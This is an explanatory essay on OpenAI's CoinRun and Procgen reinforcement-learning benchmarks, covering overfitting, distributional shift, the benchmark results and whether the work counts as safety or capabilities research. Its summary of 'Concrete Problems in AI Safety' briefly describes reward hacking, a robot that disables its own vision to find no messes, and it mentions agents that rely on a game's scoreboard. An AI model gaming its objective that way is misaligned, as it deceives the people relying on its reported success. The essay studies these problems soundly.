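# CoinRun and Procgen at OpenAI: safety research on distributional shift, or capabilities research?

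## Reinforcement learning, overfitting and the 2016 list of safety problems

OpenAI's CoinRun and Procgen Benchmark are collections of computer-generated video-game levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, and *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) expanded it into Procgen. Both measure how well agents play levels they did not see in training.

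CoinRun and Procgen could be called either safety research or capabilities research. Safety research has the main aim or effect of preventing harm from AI systems, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had listed the failure of trained systems in unfamiliar surroundings among the field's open problems. Capabilities research has the main effect of making AI systems able to do more, and an agent that can play levels it has never seen can do more than one that can't. Choosing between the labels requires knowing something about how researchers tested game-playing agents at the time, and fairly exactly what research the 2016 paper proposed.

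### Learning to cross a road

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the Atari game Freeway, for example, the agent has to steer a chicken across several lanes of traffic before time runs out. At each step the agent receives an observation, here the image on the screen, and chooses an action, such as moving up. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers. Each time the chicken reaches the top of the screen, the agent receives a reward and the chicken returns to the bottom. An episode is one play of the game, from the start until time runs out.

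OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching text, writes the total reward of an episode as R(τ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T, where τ is the episode's sequence of situations and actions and r_t is the reward at step t. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, or average over many episodes. Algorithms often shrink later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. Because the formula counts only rewards, a policy that dodges traffic and a policy that replays a memorized string of moves can earn the same total if the traffic never changes.

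### Overfitting and the missing test set

*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested whether agents trained on the standard version of the game Freeway could also play a variant. The agents used the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm in which a neural network estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. After 50 million frames of training, roughly 230 hours of play at normal speed, they averaged about 31 points per episode. Their average fell to 15.8 when they were tested, without further training, on a variant with the same graphics in which some cars speed up and slow down. Agents trained on the variant from the start reached 29.9, so its difficulty explains very little of the drop. Going up and avoiding the cars would have worked in both versions, but DQN seems to have learned something narrower.

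This is overfitting, which means that the system has fitted itself to particulars of its training cases that do not carry over to new ones. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, compares it to a student who memorizes the answers to past exams and freezes at a new question. Farebrother and colleagues paused training every 500,000 frames to test the agent on two further variants with buses and faster traffic. Its scores there rose at first, then fell as training on the standard version continued. This rise and fall is better evidence of overfitting than the final scores, which were close to zero, because agents trained from scratch on those variants also did badly.

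An agent can learn to rely on strange features of its environment. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines an agent trained on levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, where reward comes from moving to the right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The researchers then hid everything except the scoreboard, and an agent could still be trained to reach the target reward. When a game unfolds the same way each time, the numbers in the corner track progress through the level, so an agent can use them instead of the scenery.

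In supervised learning, where a system learns from examples that come with the right answers, researchers routinely check for overfitting by holding back some of the examples, training on the rest and reporting performance on the held-back set. The generalization gap is performance on the training examples minus performance on the unseen ones. This measure is useful but has known defects. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model that guesses at random on both sets has a gap of zero.

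A held-back set usually comes from the same distribution as the training set. A distribution is the range of possible cases together with how often each turns up. Doing well on new cases from the same distribution is called in-distribution generalization. If later cases come from a different distribution, there is a distributional shift, and those cases are "out of distribution". Whether a case counts as in or out of distribution depends on how one describes the distribution. The Freeway variant with changing car speeds is a different game from the one the agents trained on, yet Farebrother and colleagues treat the variants as draws from a single family of similar tasks.

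In 2018, RL researchers mostly trained an agent on a game and reported its score on that same game, which was neither kind of test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) repeated a joke that deep RL was the one part of machine learning where training on the test set was socially acceptable. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau et al., 2018), an OpenAI report, criticized the same practice and split the levels of three Sonic games into a training set and a test set.

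Testing an agent on the game it trained on is reasonable for some purposes. The field's standard benchmark, the Arcade Learning Environment, contains dozens of Atari games and is meant to test whether one learning algorithm can master many of them, with a new agent trained for each. The algorithm has to work across games, but each agent only has to be good at its own, so that game is a reasonable test. However, a high score doesn't show that the agent has learned a skill, because it could get the same score by memorizing a route.

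Testing agents on their training environments also left the field with little practice in preventing overfitting. Supervised learning has techniques for this, called regularization, such as penalizing large network weights. Deep RL rarely used them. The CoinRun paper suggests this was presumably because they bring no visible benefit when agents are tested on the environment they trained on. Farebrother and colleagues combined two of these techniques on Freeway and raised the score on the changing-speed variant from 15.8 to 20.6, still well below the score of agents trained on that variant. In 2021, Kirk and colleagues still described much current research as testing policies on exactly the environment they had trained on.

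### An agenda about accidents

Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016, two years before CoinRun. The six of them worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and one, John Schulman, later co-wrote both benchmark papers. The paper is about accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges from poor design. This definition excludes deliberate misuse, privacy and fairness, though the paper mentions the last two as related concerns.

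They also mostly avoided debates about superintelligence. They argued that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion and tended to make it speculative and imprecise, so they framed the risk in terms of ordinary machine learning. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, said the problems were minor at present but would matter for future systems.

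The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, in which case even perfect learning from unlimited data leads to harm. Sometimes the designer has a correct objective, or at least a way to judge behavior, but consulting it costs too much to do often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few judgments it gets. And sometimes the objective is correct and the harm comes from decisions based on insufficient or poorly curated training data, or on a model too simple for the task. Five research problems follow, which the authors illustrate with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

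- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for an absence of messes should not disable its own vision so that it finds none.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray phone, even though it can't ask someone about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
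- Robustness to distributional shift: the robot should recognize when it is somewhere unlike its training environment, and behave robustly there, since methods it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues group the safety problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, while scalable oversight is a problem when the objective is too difficult to evaluate often. They treat safe exploration and distributional shift as problems that arise even with a correct objective, and they attribute failures under distributional shift to the data and the model.

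### What the paper asks for under distributional shift

The paper's section on the topic, "Robustness to Distributional Change", starts with the example of people flying a plane or looking after children for the first time. They will make mistakes, and a key skill is recognizing their own ignorance. Machine learning systems often lack this skill. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong transcripts, as several of the paper's authors had seen themselves. The cleaning robot might encounter an office pet, which it had not seen in training, and try to wash it with soap.

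"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats a model's misplaced confidence as at least as worrying as its errors. If a medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, nobody flags the case for a doctor to look at. An agent that runs a power grid might wrongly but confidently conclude that a region is short of power and overload the lines. A safety check that is itself a trained system, such as a vision model that reports whether a route is clear, can fail in the same way when real-world conditions differ from its training data.

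Amodei and colleagues then set the problem up formally. A model trains on a distribution p₀ and goes to work on a possibly different distribution p*. Its developers have plenty of labeled data from p₀, meaning data with the right answers attached, and little or none from p*. They want the model to perform "reasonably" on p*, and this comes down to two demands:

1. The model often performs well on p*.
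2. The model knows when it is performing badly, and ideally can then limit the damage by acting conservatively or asking a human.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* requires a model both to perform well on the test distribution p* and to identify when its answers are wrong. A model that scores well on p* but can't identify its errors meets only one of these requirements. OpenAI's own announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), is looser, saying that systems should be robust to changes in the data "or at least fail gracefully".

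Much of the section reviews statistical methods that might help. One family assumes that only the inputs x change, while the correct answer y for any given input stays the same, so that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). Developers can then give each training example the weight p*(x)/p₀(x). If noisy recordings make up 5 percent of the training data but 50 percent of what the system meets in use, each noisy recording gets a weight of ten. This works poorly when p₀ and p* are far apart, because the weights vary so much that the estimates become unreliable. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also objects on safety grounds that nobody can test the assumption, so a system that relies on it may fail silently.

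Another family of methods makes weaker assumptions and has a more modest goal. In unsupervised risk estimation, developers use unlabeled data from p* to estimate how often the model is wrong. Even if p* differs so much from p₀ that the model can't be accurate, the estimate can still correctly show a high error rate. This helps developers detect when a model is unreliable but doesn't directly improve its performance.

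A more practical proposal from Amodei and colleagues is to train on many distributions at once, in the hope that a model that works on all of them will also work on a new one. One of them had found that this held for speech recognition. Even after such varied training, they write, developers should stress-test the model on distributions "substantially different from any in the set of training distributions", and it is probably still important to predict when an input is too novel for the model to give a good answer.

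Once a system detects an unfamiliar input, it must decide what to do, and it may not have time to ask a human. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says RL agents have options that a classifier lacks. An agent in a noisy room could move closer to the speaker, experiment where the stakes are low, or practice with an unfamiliar accent. The paper says that little RL work appeared to take this direction, perhaps because the popular RL environments were not rich enough to require it.

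"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also borrows the software engineering idea of a contract, which states what a component will do and under which conditions. It describes most machine learning systems as having an "extremely brittle implicit contract", because good performance is assured only if the training and test distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds in practice. The paper calls for systems that work under weaker conditions that engineers can reason about, such as the two distributions matching in a few specified respects.

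"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly suggests experiments with speech. Researchers would train a state-of-the-art recognizer on a standard dataset and then test it on other sets, such as noisy or accented speech. The goal is calibration, which means that about 80 percent of the transcripts to which the system assigns 80 percent confidence should be right. The recognizer could still transcribe accented speech badly, so long as it was well calibrated on the new sets and did no worse on the original data. A more ambitious proposal is a single method that could estimate a model's performance on new distributions across many tasks, from computer vision to judging the sentiment of a text. For RL, the paper proposes an environment in which an agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task, so that researchers could study how the agent should act on its own estimate of how much it has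 misheard.

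## What OpenAI built and measured, 2018 to 2019

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had mostly proposed experiments with speech. When OpenAI started building tests of generalization two years later, it used video games, beginning with existing ones.

### Sonic and its 58 levels

The Sonic benchmark, which Nichol and colleagues released in April 2018, consists of 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. The games group their levels into zones with shared scenery and objects, and the researchers drew the test levels only from zones with more than one level. In the test levels, an agent therefore mostly meets familiar objects in an unfamiliar layout. Moving right earns up to 9,000 points over a level, and finishing early earns up to 1,000 more.

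An agent may keep learning during the test. It gets a million steps (choices of action) on each test level, or about 18 hours of play. Its score is the average over every episode it plays in that time. Nichol and colleagues wanted a test that was easier than playing a new level with no practice, but short enough that experience from the training levels would matter.

Training on the 47 training levels first improved scores on the test levels, though less than one might hope. Most of OpenAI's experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps towards actions that have turned out better than expected. PPO agents with no earlier training averaged 1,489 points on the test levels, and PPO agents that had already trained on the training levels averaged 3,128. Rainbow, which adds several improvements to the DQN algorithm, reached 2,749 without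 using the training levels. A script that ignores the screen and replays whichever button presses have earned the most points scored 1,904, more than PPO with no earlier training. Four people, who practiced for two hours on the training levels and then played each test level for an hour, averaged 7,438.

The small number of levels made it hard to tell whether a new method was better. After about 50 million steps of training on the 47 levels, agents kept improving on those levels but stopped improving on the test levels. Their scores on the test levels without practice there had barely changed since the first few million steps. The test set was also small enough for a few levels to dominate the average. The pretrained PPO agents averaged 8,769 points on one level and 1,250 on another. Because people had designed the levels by hand, OpenAI couldn't easily make a few thousand more.

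### One coin at the far right

CoinRun, which OpenAI released in December 2018, replaced the hand-made levels with generated ones. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The agent earns a fixed reward for collecting the coin and nothing for partial progress. The episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Because the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that runs right and survives will also collect it. Safety researchers later moved the coin so that running right no longer guaranteed collecting it.

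A number called a seed fixes each level's layout. There are 2³² possible seeds, a little over four billion, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. For each level, the generator randomly picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number and size of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel color image centered on its character. A single image can't show how fast the character is moving, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the corner to indicate its horizontal and vertical speed.

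For the main experiment, OpenAI trained nine agents with PPO. Eight had fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and each episode used a level drawn at random from the agent's set. The ninth had an unbounded set, so it got a new level every episode and went through about two million. All nine trained for 256 million steps, so agents with fewer levels got more practice on each one. Over two million episodes, an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times on average, and an agent with 16,000 levels would play each one about 125 times.

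Each score was an average over 10,000 episodes, either on the training levels or on unseen levels from the same generator. The agents did no further learning on the unseen levels, which makes this a stricter test than the Sonic benchmark. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They also ran it with two neural networks: Nature-CNN, a small network with three convolutional (image-processing) layers that was common in Atari research, and the deeper IMPALA-CNN.

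The appendix to the CoinRun paper gives the scores, which are percentages of levels solved. The gaps are simple subtractions.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | Gap | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
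| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 4.92 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 0.84 |
| 12,000 | 89.11 | 86.41 | 2.70 | 98.14 | 97.51 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unbounded | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

The Nature-CNN agent trained on 500 levels solved 97.85 percent of those levels and 70.54 percent of unseen ones. The difference, 27.31 percentage points, is its generalization gap. The gap is close to zero for agents trained on an unbounded set of levels, because their training levels were always new too.

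Cobbe and colleagues stress that overfitting is substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. The second point fits Nature-CNN, which has a generalization gap of 1.66 points at 16,000 levels. IMPALA-CNN's gap at 16,000 levels is well within the variation between repeated runs. With either network, agents needed far more levels than the 47 available for training in the Sonic benchmark.

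The gap between an agent's scores on training levels and unseen levels can shrink because it gets better at unseen levels or worse at training levels. Both happened with Nature-CNN. When the number of training levels increased from 100 to 8,000, its gap fell by 27.74 points, as its score on unseen levels rose by 17.23 points and its score on training levels fell by 10.51. The small network could apparently master a hundred levels but not several thousand. With IMPALA-CNN, nearly all of the change in the gap came from better play on unseen levels.

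### Bigger networks and regularization

Cobbe and colleagues reported that IMPALA-CNN did better on unseen levels with every training set, but in their table the two networks tie at about 67 percent with 100 training levels. From 500 levels upwards, IMPALA-CNN, the deeper network, is clearly ahead, by almost 10 points at 500 and more than 17 at 4,000. An even larger version, with five residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, did better again. Cobbe and colleagues found that enlarging the network further brought diminishing returns and made training much slower.

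Cobbe and colleagues considered two ways to compare networks. The first is to give every agent unlimited levels and see which learns fastest, since an agent that never sees the same level twice can't overfit to particular levels. The second is to train every agent on the same 500 levels and measure performance on unseen ones. They preferred the second because well-chosen training settings, such as the size of each update, can speed up learning without helping an agent generalize, so a network could do better on the first comparison without generalizing better. In OpenAI's announcement of CoinRun, they encouraged other researchers to train on the same 500 levels so that scores on unseen levels would be comparable.

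On 500 levels they also tested regularization techniques from supervised learning, along with two ways of adding randomness:

- L2 regularization, the penalty on large network weights, noticeably reduced the gap.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also reduced the gap, but by less. The best setting switched off 10 percent.
- Data augmentation changes the training images. Here it meant covering random rectangles of the screen with random colors, and it improved scores on unseen levels.
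- Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over a batch of examples, gave a significant boost as well.
- Added randomness helped most. Either the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one, or the training rewarded the agent for keeping its choices varied. Both worked about equally well.

Agents with added randomness learned more slowly, so the researchers trained them for 512 million steps, twice as long as the agents with L2 regularization. The extra training may explain part of the advantage of the agents with added randomness.

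Combining L2 regularization, data augmentation and batch normalization gave only slightly better results than using one alone. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that these methods may address similar causes of poor generalization. They had little success combining any of them with added randomness, and didn't know why.

### Mazes and scattered coins

The CoinRun paper includes two more games, because one simple game is weak evidence for a claim about RL in general. Both added games require some memory, so the agents used IMPALA-CNN followed by an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one step to the next.

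In RandomMazes, the agent has 500 steps to find the goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. It sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. Agents overfit more here than in CoinRun. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.19 percent of them and 87.49 percent of new ones, a gap of 11.7 points. The gap was about 5.5 points at 32,000 mazes and vanished only at 128,000.

CoinRun-Platforms looks like CoinRun but scatters several coins across the platforms of a larger level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The agent has to explore, sometimes turn back, and avoid moving monsters. This makes the game much harder, and the researchers trained each agent for two billion steps. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.04 points on those levels and 2.22 on unseen ones. With 6,400 training levels, the two scores were nearly equal, at 11.71 and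 11.38.

More levels eventually improved the *training* score in CoinRun-Platforms too. It fell from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600, then climbed to 15.96 with an unbounded set. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as a curriculum. The skills an agent learns on some levels help it on others, including levels it has already seen.

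### Procgen's sixteen games

OpenAI released Procgen Benchmark in December 2019 with sixteen games, including a new version of CoinRun. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. In Heist, the player collects colored keys to unlock the way to a gem. In Leaper, which borrows from *Frogger*, the player crosses lanes of traffic and then a river on floating logs. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, and in StarPilot, the player flies a spaceship through enemy fire. The generator varies the layout, the artwork and the position or timing of objects. All sixteen games use the same image size and the same 15 actions, so researchers can train agents on any of them with the same code.

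Procgen's version of CoinRun no longer has the painted squares that showed the character's speed. Cobbe and colleagues write in the appendix that this makes the game significantly harder. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those in the 2018 table.

Each game has an easy and a hard setting. To measure generalization, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 hard levels and testing on the full range of levels. They chose 500 because agents start to generalize near that number. Training on each game usually lasts 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or 16 days for the whole set. For researchers with less computing power, they suggest 200 easy levels and 25 million steps, which cuts the total to about two days. Procgen also measures sample efficiency, meaning how well an agent performs after limited practice. For this, agents train and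 test on the full range of levels.

The games award points on different scales, so the researchers convert each game's average score R into a normalized score:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the score of an agent that trained with the screen blanked out, and R_max is roughly the highest score possible. Normalized scores usually fall between 0 and 1, and averaging them over the sixteen games gives a single number. In hard CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10. An agent that averages 8 points solves 80 percent of the levels, but its normalized score is (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6.

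An R_min of 5 means an agent that can't see anything still solves about half of the hard CoinRun levels. In the 2018 results, agents trained on 100 levels solved about 67 percent of unseen ones, but many of the levels they solved may have been ones an agent could pass without seeing. The two versions of the game differ, so the comparison is rough.

A normalized score of 1 also means different things in different games. In eleven games it is the maximum possible score, which is easy to work out. In CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, the researchers estimated the maximum from many generated levels. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score that PPO reached after eight billion steps. They considered that agent very close to optimal, but a better one could in principle score above 1.

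### How much variety agents needed

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment across all sixteen Procgen games, with training sets from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, as in the earlier experiment, training scores rose once the training set was large enough.

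Training on varied levels also helps agents find rewards. In eight of the games, the researchers trained PPO on just one difficult level. Random play almost never earns a reward on these levels, and after 200 million steps the agents still averaged zero. On a varied set, an agent can start with easier levels and build up to harder ones. Varied training therefore improves both learning and generalization, and an experiment that reports only scores on new levels can't separate the two effects.

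Agents trained with PPO on the recommended 500 levels overfitted in most games. In a few games, the gap between scores on training and unseen levels was small only because the agents played badly on both.

Another experiment imitated the way researchers trained agents on Atari. Each episode started with the same level rather than a random one, and the agent moved to the next level in a fixed order each time it succeeded. If it failed, the episode ended. In most games the agents became competent at the opening levels and their scores rose, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

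This result is less surprising than it sounds. The agents rarely got past the twentieth level, so they had in effect trained on about twenty levels, a fifth of the smallest set in the main experiment. Severe overfitting is to be expected with so few levels, but it could not be detected from the rising scores.

### Larger networks, and PPO against Rainbow

Cobbe and colleagues compared four networks on Procgen: Nature-CNN, IMPALA-CNN, and two versions of IMPALA-CNN with two and four times as many channels per layer. The largest had about sixteen times as many parameters as the original IMPALA-CNN. The larger networks learned faster from unlimited levels and did better on unseen levels after training on 500, though the gains varied by game. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn. In 2018 it had solved about 90 percent of CoinRun levels when trained on enough of them, so its weakness would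 have been easy to miss in tests on that game alone.

The researchers compared PPO with Rainbow by training and testing agents on the full range of levels. The comparison therefore tests how well the algorithms learn from varied experience, and involves no generalization gap. Rainbow had outperformed PPO on Sonic when both started from scratch, but on Procgen, with its default settings, it learned only trivial behavior. The researchers suspected that such diverse levels made the updates too erratic, so they averaged the updates over eight parallel copies of the algorithm, which helped a lot. PPO was still much more consistent, although Rainbow did significantly better in several games. The researchers could not explain why Rainbow remained unstable in others.

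### Scores since 2019

The next large set of Procgen results came from a competition at NeurIPS 2020, a machine learning conference. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 545 people registered and ten teams reached the final. Teams submitted the code for training an agent, and the organizers ran it on twenty games, including four new ones that the participants never saw, so a method that worked only on the public games would have lost points.

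Agents trained for eight million steps and at most two hours on one GPU. They had 200 training levels per game in the generalization track and unlimited levels in the sample-efficiency track. Both tracks tested them on 1,000 randomly chosen levels per game and used the normalized score. The difference between a team's two scores shows roughly how much the 200-level limit lowered its score.

| Entry | Based on | 200 levels | Unlimited levels | Difference |
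|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI (winner of both tracks) | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.608 | 0.768 | 0.160 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 | 0.141 |
| Joao Schapke | Policy-on Policy-off Policy Optimization | 0.445 | 0.734 | 0.290 |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 | 0.169 |

The winning entry, from the Toyota Research Institute, scored three times as high as the baseline when training was limited to 200 levels. It used Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), an OpenAI extension of PPO that partly separates learning what to do from learning to predict reward, so it learns more from the same experience. Yet the 200-level limit lowered the winner's score by 0.160, almost as much as the baseline's 0.169. By this measure, most of the improvement over the baseline came from learning more in eight million steps. The winner looks better in proportional terms, because it kept 79 percent of its unlimited-level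 score while the baseline kept 54 percent. Both comparisons are rough, because finalists could submit different code to each track and the organizers counted the best of three attempts.

Joao Schapke's entry came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200 levels. This supports the CoinRun researchers' earlier worry that learning fast on unlimited levels doesn't guarantee generalizing well from a few.

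The competition also raises the possibility that some of the 2018 gains from regularization came from making up for an untuned agent. MSRL came second in the generalization track with ordinary PPO, mainly by tuning its settings and adding L2 regularization. The team found no benefit from data augmentation, batch normalization or dropout, all of which had helped in CoinRun. Mohanty and colleagues note that once a team had optimized its network and algorithm, the gain from data augmentation was sometimes insignificant.

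Later research has produced higher overall scores, but often without measuring the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested an agent called Dreamer on more than 150 tasks, including Procgen, using the same settings for all of them. Dreamer learns to predict the results of its actions and practices on those predictions. The preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports an average normalized score of 0.660 on Procgen after 50 million steps, compared with 0.649 for PPG and 0.428 for the researchers' version of PPO.

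Dreamer's lead over PPG, a method from 2020, is small and depends heavily on the game. Dreamer averaged 9.86 points out of 10 in CoinRun, against 8.98 for PPG, and 8.51 in Heist, against 3.77. But in BigFish, PPG averaged 31.26 and Dreamer 8.62.

Some newer work uses Procgen to test whether a *learning algorithm* carries over to new games. On Google DeepMind's page about DiscoRL, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a neural network that replaces a hand-written rule for updating an agent. They developed it by having many agents learn 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents on Procgen, which had played no part in its development. A later version was developed using Procgen as well, so Procgen was not an independent test of that version. Procgen is also one of several tests for agents that plan ahead. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses 20 levels of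 each game alongside OSWorld, a set of tasks on a computer desktop.

Researchers who measure generalization use different versions of the test. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) trains PPO agents on 500 hard levels and calls this the standard protocol. A penalty favoring simpler networks raised final scores on unseen levels in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and sped up learning in Jumper. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) also claims to follow the standard protocol, but trains on 200 easy levels. The difficulty setting makes a large difference to normalized scores. In StarPilot, an average of 30 points is a normalized score of 0.85 on hard and 0.45 on easy.

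Even within one protocol, a small generalization gap can mean that agents learned little rather than that they generalize well. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of eight Procgen games and compared them with an agent that acts at random. After eight million steps, the average gap in CoinRun was 0.02 points out of 10, but the agents averaged only 5.72 on unseen levels, not far above the 5 points that an agent can get with the screen blanked out.

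The way a researcher picks the agent's actions during a test can matter just as much. A PPO policy gives each action a probability, and the tester can either sample from those probabilities or always take the most likely action. In the game Miner, the same agents averaged 5.93 points on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action, while an agent acting purely at random got 1.17. A finalist in the 2020 competition had similarly found that an agent got stuck in one place when it always took the most likely action.

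Keshari checked the code behind twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which tested agents on unseen levels. All eleven drew actions at random for agents of this type, though nine didn't set this explicitly in their testing code. Six, including OpenAI's original Procgen code, reported a running average from tests run during training, so their scores combine results from several versions of the agent. Keshari doesn't claim that any published result is wrong.

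Heist is the most worrying case. After eight million steps, Keshari's agents averaged 2.88 points on unseen levels, compared with 3.15 for random play. In a run of 25 million steps with a different training setup, the score on training levels rose to 6.94, but the score on unseen levels stayed at 3.00. OpenAI's agents seem to have had the same trouble in 2019. Keshari reads their final score on unseen easy levels of Heist as about 2, which is no better than random play.

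## Three ways to classify the work

CoinRun and Procgen can be classified in at least three defensible ways, and scores on the benchmarks don't show which is right. They could be capabilities research, because OpenAI built them to get better RL agents. They could be robustness research, and therefore safety research, because systems that fail in unfamiliar situations cause accidents. Or they could be neutral measuring tools that became part of safety research only when safety researchers started using them.

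Nobody seems to have argued for any of these classifications at length in print. The case for each is a reconstruction from the papers, the announcements and the authors' other work, though the capabilities case needs much less reconstruction than the other two.

### What OpenAI said the benchmarks were for

In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues present their subject as overfitting and close by hoping to "iterate towards more generalizable agents". In the announcement, they describe CoinRun as a measure of how well an agent transfers its experience to "novel situations", and suggest further research on environment complexity, networks with memory, and combining regularization techniques.

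Neither text mentions safety, accidents or distributional shift. In the paper's most alarming phrase, agents that have mastered ten levels of a game "often fail catastrophically" on the eleventh, meaning that they lose the game. Robots come up once, in a comparison between the paper's data augmentation and a technique for moving robots from simulation to the real world. The comparison is there to explain the method, and the paper doesn't discuss what a badly prepared robot might do.

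Cobbe and colleagues are more explicit about wanting capability in the Procgen paper, which they end by looking forward to "more capable and efficient algorithms". OpenAI's announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), ends with nearly the same phrase about agents. It also expresses the hope that the benchmark will help the wider field create better RL algorithms faster. Again, neither text gives a safety motive. The word "safety" appears in the paper only in the name of another benchmark, Safety Gym.

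Some of the paper's vocabulary is weaker evidence than it looks. An appendix is titled "Core Capabilities in RL", but Cobbe and colleagues took the idea from bsuite, an earlier collection of small test environments, where core capabilities are separate skills such as exploration and memory, rather than "capabilities" as a contrast to safety. The word "robust" shouldn't count for much as evidence of safety research either. They write that an agent needs a policy that is "robust across all axes of variation", by which they mean the variation the level generator produces.

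Neither paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, although Schulman had co-written it. If he and his co-authors had thought of the benchmarks as progress on one of its five problems, they could easily have said so.

In March 2019, between the releases of CoinRun and Procgen, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company structure and described its roughly 100 staff as working in three areas: capabilities (advancing what AI systems can do), safety (ensuring that those systems are aligned with human values), and policy (ensuring appropriate governance). OpenAI did not sort individual projects into these areas, but a benchmark whose authors want more capable algorithms easily fits the description of capabilities.

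It fits partly because OpenAI defined safety narrowly. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned exactly what its owners want but still ruins a carpet because it trained only on hard floors. Amodei and colleagues would count this as an accident, of the kind that can happen even with a correct objective. Under the 2019 wording, it looks more like a shortage of capability. But that wording is a one-line gloss in an announcement about corporate structure, so it is weak evidence.

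The record doesn't quite show which of the three areas the authors worked in. Both papers give every author's affiliation simply as OpenAI. In the Procgen announcement, OpenAI calls the benchmark the standard research platform of its "RL team", so that team used it and probably made it. Manke, introducing a UC Berkeley interview with Schulman, writes that Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, but doesn't say when he started. Most likely, the benchmarks came out of the RL team and OpenAI would have classified that team as capabilities, though none of these documents lists the team's members.

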